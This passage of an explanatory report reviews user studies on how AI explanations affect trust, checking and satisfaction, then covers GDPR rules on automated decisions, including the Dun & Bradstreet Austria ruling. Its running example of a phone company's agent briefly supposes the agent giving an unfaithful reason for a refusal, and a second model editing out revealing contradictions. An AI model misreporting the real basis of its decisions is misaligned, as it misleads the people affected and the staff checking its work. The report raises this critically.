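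The rest of the conclusion seems inconsistent with the table. By the researchers' own formula, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other four groups should have known no more. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between the two acceptance rates, a simple measure of discernment, from 6 points with the answer only to 15 with the summary, 16 with the one-sided case, and 21 with either the trace or the case for and against.

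These differences could also be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups, even if every judgement had been independent. The judgements were not independent, since each person made several. The case for two-sided explanations rests mostly on the gap between 54.2% and 46.9%, which is well within that range. The rise in right answers accepted with the trace is at the edge of it. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

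The result matters less to an operator whose agent is rarely wrong. If an agent were right nine times in ten and people kept the same acceptance rates, false trust would be between 7% and 9% in all five groups. The trace would then lead to more correct judgements (72%) than the case for and against (66%), because the arguments against led people to reject some right answers. In a sample problem that Palod and colleagues reproduce, the model solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could make in such a calculation, none of which the model had made. A worker who read a similar list under every sound refusal would probably learn to skip it.

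The study also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for the one-sided case (83.0%), although a different model wrote it, and least often for the trace (56.5%). When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers as correct, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. People seem to have treated a confusing trace as a warning about the answer, and they had no such warning when the trace was easy to follow.

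Participants who knew how to solve a problem did as well with the bare answer (80.0% correct) as with any explanation. Those who couldn't solve it did worst with the bare answer (46.7%) and best with the trace (58.9%). These subgroups are even smaller, but the pattern is plausible because someone who can check an answer has little need for an argument in its favour.

### Sources and contradictions

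A larger experiment with easier material gives firmer results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

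| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no sources. Some of the acceptance in the table is therefore agreement with mistakes that people would have made anyway.

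Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When Theta gave both explanations and sources, much of the protection against wrong answers disappeared.

The benefit of sources is surprising given how few people used them. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. People who opened a source spent about twice as long on a question. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for all of this difference. Some participants also took the presence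 of links as a sign that an answer was credible. That did little harm in this experiment because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but poor sources would make an agent's answers seem just as credible to these people.

Participants also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. They accepted 69.7% of the answers with these explanations and 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. In one case, Theta's explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. An acceptance rate of 69.7% is also still high for wrong answers contradicted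 by their own explanations.

This finding should worry an operator that has a second model tidy up its agent's explanations. If the phone agent writes that an applicant has a good payment record and then refuses them for missed payments, the contradiction gives the worker a reason to check the decision. If the second model edited out the contradiction, the worker would lose that reason and the refusal would still be faulty.

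### People who trust the system check less

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use an AI system's judgements when they can easily check the evidence. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and got half of the claims wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each judgement in the same window. They then chose whether to use the AI's judgement or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the judgement, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third got no explanation.

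Participants accepted 73% of the AI's right judgements and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither figure differed significantly between the groups. They told right judgements from wrong ones much better than participants in the studies by Palod and Kim and their colleagues, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Participants with doubts could also choose more research without having to say that the AI was wrong. Call-centre workers have a similar option if they can refer a refusal to a colleague.

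Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. This makes it less surprising that the explanations had so little effect, because people who can read the evidence don't have to rely on the system. Explanations did replace some of the reading. Of the people with no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read about the judgement and 55% of those who read about the uncertainty.

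Trust ratings correlated positively with accepting the AI's judgement (0.43) and using its explanations (0.26), but negatively with using the evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote that they had to check the system's claims because they didn't trust it. People who read the documents may also have found mistakes and lost trust as a result. Either way, an operator that uses explanations to raise its staff's trust scores should find out whether staff have also stopped checking the evidence.

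These correlations are uncertain. Warren and colleagues also report that, in each of the three groups, people who trusted the AI more tended to accept its judgement less, which is almost impossible to reconcile with a positive correlation overall. The three figures average −0.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of evidence, so they probably describe that relationship instead. It is also unclear what the questionnaire measured. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026), one of the study's authors, treats the trust ratings as a measure of subjective reliance.

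The certainty percentages had a clearer effect. People accepted 63% of the judgements with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had arranged the claims so that the system was wrong equally often at both levels of certainty, so the percentage did not indicate whether a judgement was correct. An operator should check that its agent's stated confidence matches its error rate before showing the figure to staff. Even then, the benefit may be limited. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that confidence scores calibrated people's trust without making their decisions more accurate.

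### The cost of checking

The evidence so far could suggest that explanations mainly make people more compliant. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave a more hopeful account, in which explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make it easier to check the AI's answer than to do the task without help. Raees and Papangelis summarize this account as saying that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. They are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss, where a mistake could be embarrassing, than about whether a tweet sounds positive.

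A simple version of the account treats checking as a purchase. It is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the person's estimate of the chance that the agent is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong decision, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the call-centre worker thinks that one refusal in 20 is faulty, and a faulty refusal costs the company €60. A check is then worth €3. If the worker has to request the credit file again and compare it with the form by hand, it takes ten minutes and costs €4 in wages. The worker lets the refusal stand.

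Now suppose the agent's explanation shows the name and date of birth on the credit file beside those on the application. The check takes one minute and costs 40 cents, so the worker does it and sees that the file belongs to someone else. Suppose instead that the explanation describes the applicant's missed payments in three confidently worded paragraphs, which convince the worker that only one refusal in 200 is faulty. A check is then worth 30 cents, less than the 40 cents a one-minute check costs, so the worker doesn't do it.

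An explanation can therefore change c or p, and only a fall in c encourages checking. This helps explain the experimental results. Most of Palod's participants could not check the answers with reasonable effort, because following a proof closely enough to find its mistake is nearly as hard as solving the problem. The explanations could still affect how likely the answers seemed to be correct. Kim's participants could check by following a link, and did so about a quarter of the time. In Warren's study, the documents were in the same window, and nearly everyone read some of them.

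That fits the account but does not properly test it, because the experiments also differed in their questions, instructions and pay. Warren and colleagues, for instance, told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable and had them choose between using the judgement and doing more research, which invited them to look for reasons. A direct test would keep the task and the explanation's content fixed and vary only how long a check takes.

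Results in the wider literature are mixed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, methods that made people think harder or get a second opinion tended to improve reliance. Explanations based on the system's input features or on similar examples generally had no effect, as we would expect if they don't make the AI's decisions easier to check. Knowing that income counted for −2.5 points, for example, doesn't help a worker find out whether the credit file belongs to the applicant. But 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople, who often had no stake in the task and so had little reason to check, and seven used a simulated AI.

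The account has two weaknesses when the decision is about someone else. First, the person who does the check may not bear the loss from a wrong decision. A faulty refusal loses the applicant the contract, while checking it takes a minute from a worker who may have a target for calls per hour. If the worker counts only their own loss, L can be close to zero, and then no explanation makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. The company can change this by giving staff time for checks and rewarding them for the faulty refusals they find.

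Second, a quick check is useful only if it tests the real reason for the decision. If the agent attributes a refusal to a short credit history when the real reason was a mismatched address, the worker looks up the credit history, sees that it is short, and upholds the refusal with more confidence than before. Checking an unfaithful explanation can therefore lead to over-reliance.

Most of this research does not address whether explanations faithfully describe how a system reached its answer. Kim and colleagues state that Theta's explanations are arguments for an answer and may not describe how the system reached it. This matters little for a factual question, because the user wants to know whether the answer is true. For a refusal, the agent's reasons matter too, and neither sources nor the action record can show which facts it acted on.

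### Explaining only when trust is too low or too high

If explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, an operator might show explanations only to people who accept too few. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

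Doctors' trust at the end of one case strongly predicted what they did in the next. They switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures exclude cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis already matched the AI's.

The researchers then adjusted the explanations. A participant whose trust had fallen below 5 saw a short argument for the AI's answer, and one whose trust had risen above 8 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. In between, the AI gave no explanation. In the last experiment, the advice came from a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 laypeople used each version:

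| | No explanations | Explanations adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Explanations worked less well when they appeared every time. Doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw supporting arguments than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations encounter more misleading ones and stop believing explanations in general. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance.

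This is the most direct evidence that explanations can make reliance more appropriate. However, the comparison covers moments when trust was very low or very high, and the adjusted explanations may have changed which participants reached those levels. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors in each.

A high trust score can be appropriate if the AI is reliable enough. In most of these experiments the AI was right in 71% of cases, so a score of 9 out of 10 was probably too high. The same score would be reasonable for an agent that is right 99% of the time, and listing reasons to doubt each of that agent's decisions would mostly lead people to overturn good ones. Srinivasan and Thomason accept this, and suggest comparing trust with the system's actual reliability instead of with a fixed threshold.

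The phone company would find the method hard to copy. Staff would have to rate their trust after every refusal, because the best estimate based on people's behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust they reported. The company would also have to tell staff soon after each case whether the agent had been right. Someone who checks might find a wrong credit file within days. But when the agent refuses an applicant as a bad risk, the company never finds out whether that person would have paid.

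## What makes an explanation satisfying, and what does satisfaction show?

People who ask for an explanation usually stop asking once an answer satisfies them. Besold and Uckelman argue that people ask because of an "epistemic longing", a desire to know more than they do, and that an explanation has to end this longing. It must be useful to the recipient, be close enough to the truth, and leave them believing that their search is over. Besold and Uckelman call this last condition epistemic satisfaction, and an explanation can fail it even when it meets the others. For example, the phone company could send the refused applicant a correct account of their score, and the applicant might still call because they wanted to know why nobody had offered them a contract with a deposit.

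A false account can also end the search for an explanation. In Besold and Uckelman's example, people who believed that Zeus threw thunderbolts had an explanation of thunder that satisfied them and gave them something to do, such as making a sacrifice. Besold and Uckelman's truth condition makes this a poor explanation, but that doesn't help someone who receives a false account, because satisfaction feels the same whether the account is true or false. An applicant who is satisfied with the false letter about credit history has no reason to keep asking, so they are unlikely to find the mistake.

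Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can decide for someone else whether an explanation works, so an operator that wants to know whether its explanations satisfy people has to ask them.

### The explanation satisfaction scale

Many researchers ask with some version of a questionnaire by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. After working with the system and its explanations, users rate their agreement with eight statements, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In shortened form, the statements are:

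1. From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when I should trust the system and when I shouldn't.

Researchers average the answers or add them up for a total from 8 to 40. The user study in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still used the scale, with its eight statements slightly reworded.

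Only the second statement is directly about satisfaction. The first measures perceived understanding, and the last two measure whether people believe they can tell when the system is right. No statement is about whether the explanation is true, which most users couldn't know, so the applicant with the false letter could agree with nearly all of them.

People who tend to agree with statements also produce higher scores on the scale, because agreement always raises the score. The draft had a ninth statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, for which agreement lowered the score. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it after many of the 35 practitioners who reviewed the draft found it confusing. As a result, the scale has two statements that raise the score for detail and completeness, and none that directly lowers it for padding.

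Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a checklist of explanation "goodness", with seven yes-or-no items on much the same topics as the satisfaction scale. Researchers or experts who did not create the explanations fill in the checklist by examining them, while users fill in the satisfaction scale after receiving explanations during a task. An explanation of the phone agent's scoring formula might pass every item on the checklist and still disappoint an applicant who had asked about the deposit.

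The original evidence for the scale is thin. Answers to its statements agreed well with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.86), but that doesn't establish what the statements measure. Hoffman and colleagues also had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not a statistically significant one with so few people. The final scale has a maximum of 40 points, so the volunteers presumably used a longer version.

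### What people like in an explanation

People tend to like short explanations, as the 2018 experiment on length found. They also like explanations that agree with what they already think. When Ahn and Alikhani asked participants why they preferred one explanation to another, about 19% of the written answers mentioned a factor that the participant considered essential or unnecessary for the decision. One participant wrote, "There is no other reason that matters." These answers were mainly about decisions that require little specialist knowledge, where people have views of their own. Whether to approve a phone contract is probably such a decision. An applicant who thinks that only missed payments should count will find a letter about missed payments more convincing than one about a mismatched address, whichever was the real reason.

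There is little direct evidence that explanations satisfy people more when they match the question asked, though this seems likely. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works out what kind of explanation a question calls for, runs a suitable method and has a language model write up the result. Twenty students and researchers who work with AI each assessed 15 of its answers about diabetes predictions. More than 90% responded positively about trust and about whether the explanations satisfied their curiosity, but only 67% felt that the system met their overall needs. Some still had doubts about how the system worked. The study didn't compare the system with any other, so we can't tell from these ratings whether matching explanations to questions made people more satisfied.

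The ratings also seem at odds with another of Chari and colleagues' results. In an automatic check, 170 written explanations scored only 25% for faithfulness to the material they summarised, a problem participants had no easy way to notice.

Visual explanations may raise satisfaction slightly. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics using an AI's advice and one of six kinds of support (18 people per group). Average satisfaction rose from 5.28 to 5.78 with visual explanations, which highlighted and labelled the parts of an image that the AI had used. That result was borderline (p = 0.050), and none of the other five kinds of support, including text explanations, raised satisfaction significantly. With six tests, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is about one in four.

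### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Contrastive explanations should satisfy people if they are short and focused on the question. Winikoff tested this with explanations that his algorithm generated from a goal-plan tree and he then put into plain English. He received 161 responses from an online panel and kept 104, excluding 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed too much.

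Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one contrastive explanations, and one no explanations. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for example, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer. At the end, all participants saw both explanations for each of the six scenarios and chose between them.

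| Action | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes the batter by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station | It is not at the charging station | Full |
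| Drone hands supplies to a rescuer | It is with the rescuer and has supplies that it has not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| Drone flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No significant preference |

In both scenarios, the short contrastive explanation seems to have answered a question that few people would have asked. In the spatula scenario, it made a comparison with tossing the pancake, which few people had probably considered. In the charging station scenario, most people would want to know why the drone was leaving its mission, and the answer is that its battery was low. The explanation left this out because it compared flying to the station with charging the battery.

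Ratings of the explanations did not reflect any of this. In all six scenarios, people who received contrastive explanations rated their quality about the same as people who received full ones, and the two groups were about equally likely to think the level of detail was right. One likely reason is that people notice what an explanation leaves out when they can compare it with another version, and these people saw only one. The phone applicant can't make that comparison either, because the company sends only one letter.

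Trust did differ. After the third scenario for each system, participants rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The medians were:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

Winikoff's paper swaps the two medians for full explanations between one passage and another. Whichever order is correct, contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference was not significant either.

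Full explanations significantly lowered people's belief that the system had acted correctly, compared with no explanation, at least in the spatula and charging-station scenarios. Yet in the same two scenarios, people who saw both versions preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one.

Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. For instance, the full explanation of the trip to the cupboard contained five reasons, including that the robot had not yet collected the ingredients. He also cites earlier work by Kaptein and colleagues, in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations contained information people already had.

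In the last two drone scenarios, the drone's job was to deliver supplies, but the full explanations referred to a task to guide the rescuer. The contrastive explanations left that task out, so part of their advantage for the drone may also have come from omitting what looked like a mistake.

Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate. The experiment can't show whether short explanations would also raise trust in a system that made mistakes. Participants rated their general trust in technology before reading about either system, and these ratings correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38).

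### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can satisfy people without telling them anything. In 1978, Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Researchers now call such explanations placebic. For example, a phone company might tell an applicant, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria."

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested placebic explanations on 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, a third of them received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received placebic ones, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the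 most benefits in the long run. The rest saw only the right answers.

In the test, people who received useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebic explanations and 2.87 years after none. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was significant, but satisfaction with the agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between those two groups.

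However, that measure of satisfaction was rather broad. It averaged three statements, only one of which was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it. A measure focused on the explanations might have shown a difference between the groups, although the groups did not differ significantly on three statements about how helpful the explanations were.

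Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had already found a similar pattern with chess. The useful explanations named the tactic, for example that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook at once. The placebic ones called the move the most advantageous. People who received useful explanations scored higher on later puzzles than those who received placebic ones. The 96 people who completed the survey reported similar satisfaction with the agent whether they received useful, placebic or no explanations. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

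Neither experiment confirmed the researchers' expectation that any coherent explanation would satisfy people more than no explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations in the chess study annoyed people by interrupting the game.

Participants in the pension study who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction) and found the explanations more helpful (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). A satisfaction score can therefore reflect how things went for the person as well as what the explanation contained. Refused applicants will probably give lower ratings than accepted applicants to letters of the same quality.

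### Preferring the less useful explanation

People in the pension study did not notice the difference between good and bad explanations, but in other experiments people noticed a difference and chose the worse one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four. It explained half of its advice with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised, and the other half with four pictures of meals it classed as similar.

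Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients to the one that showed pictures, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. When the AI's advice was right, people did about equally well with either kind. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with pictures but only 48% of the time with ingredients, the kind most people preferred.

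Their preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions instead of judging the meals themselves, and 62% preferred the pictures. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because predicting the AI forced people to study the explanations, and the pictures took less effort. People who are judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the advice. Thinking aloud may also have changed the result. In a small follow-up, eleven people thought aloud while judging meals, and eight of them preferred the pictures. A company that tests its letters by having people read them carefully in an interview may therefore learn little about applicants who glance at them on a phone.

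Later research on agents found the same gap. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) asked people to work out what simulated motorway cars prioritised most, such as speed or driving in the right-hand lane. The explanation was a video of what would have happened if the car had acted differently, a bar chart of the action's reward components, or both. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation, or only clips of the car driving, and then rated their satisfaction on a seven-point version of Hoffman's scale.

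| What participants saw | Correct answers | Mean satisfaction (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | 5.40 |
| Clips and alternative outcomes | 42% | 4.90 |
| Clips and reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Clips and both explanations | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination led to significantly more correct answers than any other condition. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between conditions, and its average was highest among the people who received no explanation and performed worst.

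In the second study, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation and ranked them. The video came first for 57%, although they answered only 40% of questions correctly with it. The combination came last for 53%, although they answered 63% correctly with it. One participant called it too confusing. Amitai and colleagues always showed the combination last, so some people may have been tired by then. But the combination also led to more correct answers in the first study, where order could not have affected the results.

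In Winikoff's spatula and charging-station scenarios, people had good reason to prefer the explanation that contained the missing fact, so the preferred explanation isn't always the least helpful one. Preferences reflect effort, familiarity and the immediate task as well as usefulness, and a rating doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### What a satisfaction score can tell an operator

Satisfaction is a fair measure of whether people think their question has been answered, since they are the best judges of that. Low scores can also show that a letter is confusing or leaves out something people wanted to know. If refused applicants regularly give the phone company's letter a low score for completeness, the company should find out what they were hoping to learn.

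The experiments provide little evidence that satisfied people are more willing to keep using an agent or to accept its refusals, though this is reasonable to expect. Buçinca and colleagues asked people which AI they would rather use for more meals, which measures intention rather than later use. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people who said they trusted or understood an AI system did not always follow its suggestions. The company would learn more by counting how many applicants call again, dispute the refusal or leave for a competitor.

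Accepting a refusal is good for an applicant only if the refusal was correct. Suppose a company refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them by mistake, and sends each a letter explaining the decision. Thirty applicants dispute the decision, including 15 of the 20 who were refused by mistake. If the company had sent a more satisfying letter, and only ten had disputed the decision, five of them refused by mistake, complaints would have been two-thirds lower, but the number of applicants accepting a mistaken refusal would have risen from five to 15.

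A satisfaction score does not measure whether an explanation is faithful, whether its recipient understands the agent, or whether the decision was right. To test how much the score depends on the explanation's content, the company can give one group of volunteers the real letter and another group a placebic letter, which has the same refusal and polite tone but gives no real reasons. If both letters get the same score, people are probably rating the tone, and the company still has to test whether the real letter tells them anything.

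## What explanation does the law require?

A letter that gives no real reasons may satisfy applicants as well as one that does. But a company in the European Union that refused people automatically and sent them only such a letter would probably be breaking the law. Elsewhere, a company's duties depend on the kind of decision and often on whether a person took any part in it.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

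The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For an AI agent, the controller is normally the operator.

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that European data-protection authorities have read the article as a ban. On that reading, it binds operators even when nobody objects. An operator may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the operator relies on a contract or on consent, the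 person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 cover what the operator has to tell people. Article 13 applies when the operator collects data from the person, as the phone company does with its application form. Article 14 applies when the data comes from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 applies when the person asks for the information. All three require the operator to disclose that it makes automated decisions, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to explain what the decision could mean for the person.

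An operator can't avoid these rules by having someone click "confirm". Guidelines the authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published more detailed guidance in July 2025. The AP expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025). A call-centre worker who sees only the agent's score and upholds nearly every refusal would be unlikely to meet that standard.

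Companies other than the one that makes the final decision may also have duties. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. So if the phone company bought a ready-made score and refused almost everyone below a certain level, Article 22 would also apply to the bureau that supplied the score.

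### Did the GDPR create a right to an explanation?

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether any of this entitled people to know why they themselves had been refused. The preamble lists safeguards for automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Article 22 repeats the other main safeguards but omits this one. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU regulation but doesn't itself create duties.

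Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made the best-known case against the right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, published before the GDPR took effect. They argued that lawmakers seemed to have dropped the right on purpose, since an earlier draft had included it. In their view, Article 15 gave people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. The phone company could then tell every applicant that it considers income, length of residence and payment history, but would not have to tell those it refused which of these had led to the refusal.

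The opposing argument is that the information is meant to help people exercise their right to contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it. Information that doesn't help with this is not very "meaningful". The wording of Articles 13 to 15 is vague enough to support either reading, and the EU's highest court did not choose between them until 2025.

### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

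The case was much like the phone company's. An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist in such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

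Dun & Bradstreet had given CK only a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had already done enough. CK then sued to have the court's decision enforced.

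By then there were signs that the information was wrong as well as thin. The score CK had received indicated very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least four things:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
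- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check that these were accurate, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the older dispute in favour of affected people. It held that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced for them. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it, so without an explanation the right to contest would not fully protect them.

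The explanation must set out "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so the phone company's false letter about credit history would fail however clear it was. The Court also held that if the Vienna court found that the favourable score Dun & Bradstreet had given CK differed from the assessment that led to her being refused, the company would have to explain the difference.

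The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process is enough. Either could be accurate and still tell most people nothing. By the same reasoning, the phone company could not meet its duty by sending the applicant its agent's full log or pages of reasoning trace. It also could not use complexity as an excuse, because the Court held that an operator must explain even a complicated process.

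The Court suggested that, for credit profiles like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation. The suggestion is fairly cautious, because it leaves the decision to the national court and doesn't remove the requirement to describe what the operator actually did.

If the phone company's agent used the scoring formula, a refusal letter that followed the judgment might read:

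> Our computer system refused your application, and no member of staff reviewed it. The system used your income, the time you have lived at your address, and one missed payment in the file we received from the credit bureau. The missed payment counted most against you. Without it, we would have accepted you.

The letter names the source of the missed-payment record, in case the record is wrong, and contains nothing that would help a competitor copy the formula.

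The applicant still has to take the company's word that the letter describes the real process. The Vienna court had asked whether people must receive enough information to check this for themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that they can use their general right of access to check that their personal data is correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list or require the company to hand over other people's scores. Someone who suspects an explanation is false will therefore usually need a regulator or a court to check it. Data-protection authorities can require an operator to provide all the information they need.

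### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule, because the person's rights and the company's must be balanced case by case.

If the company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which balances the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The result might be full disclosure, partial disclosure or a description that leaves out the sensitive parts. The preamble to the GDPR rules out withholding all information.

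This procedure protects companies better than it may first appear. The phone company would not have to publish the weights in its formula just because an applicant asked. But it would have to show them to someone independent, who could also check whether the letter matched the formula.

The judgment has already had effects. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied it on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). But court cases are slow. The Court of Justice ruled for CK more than five years after the Austrian court first found that she had not received enough information.

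### What the Dutch authority expects in an explanation

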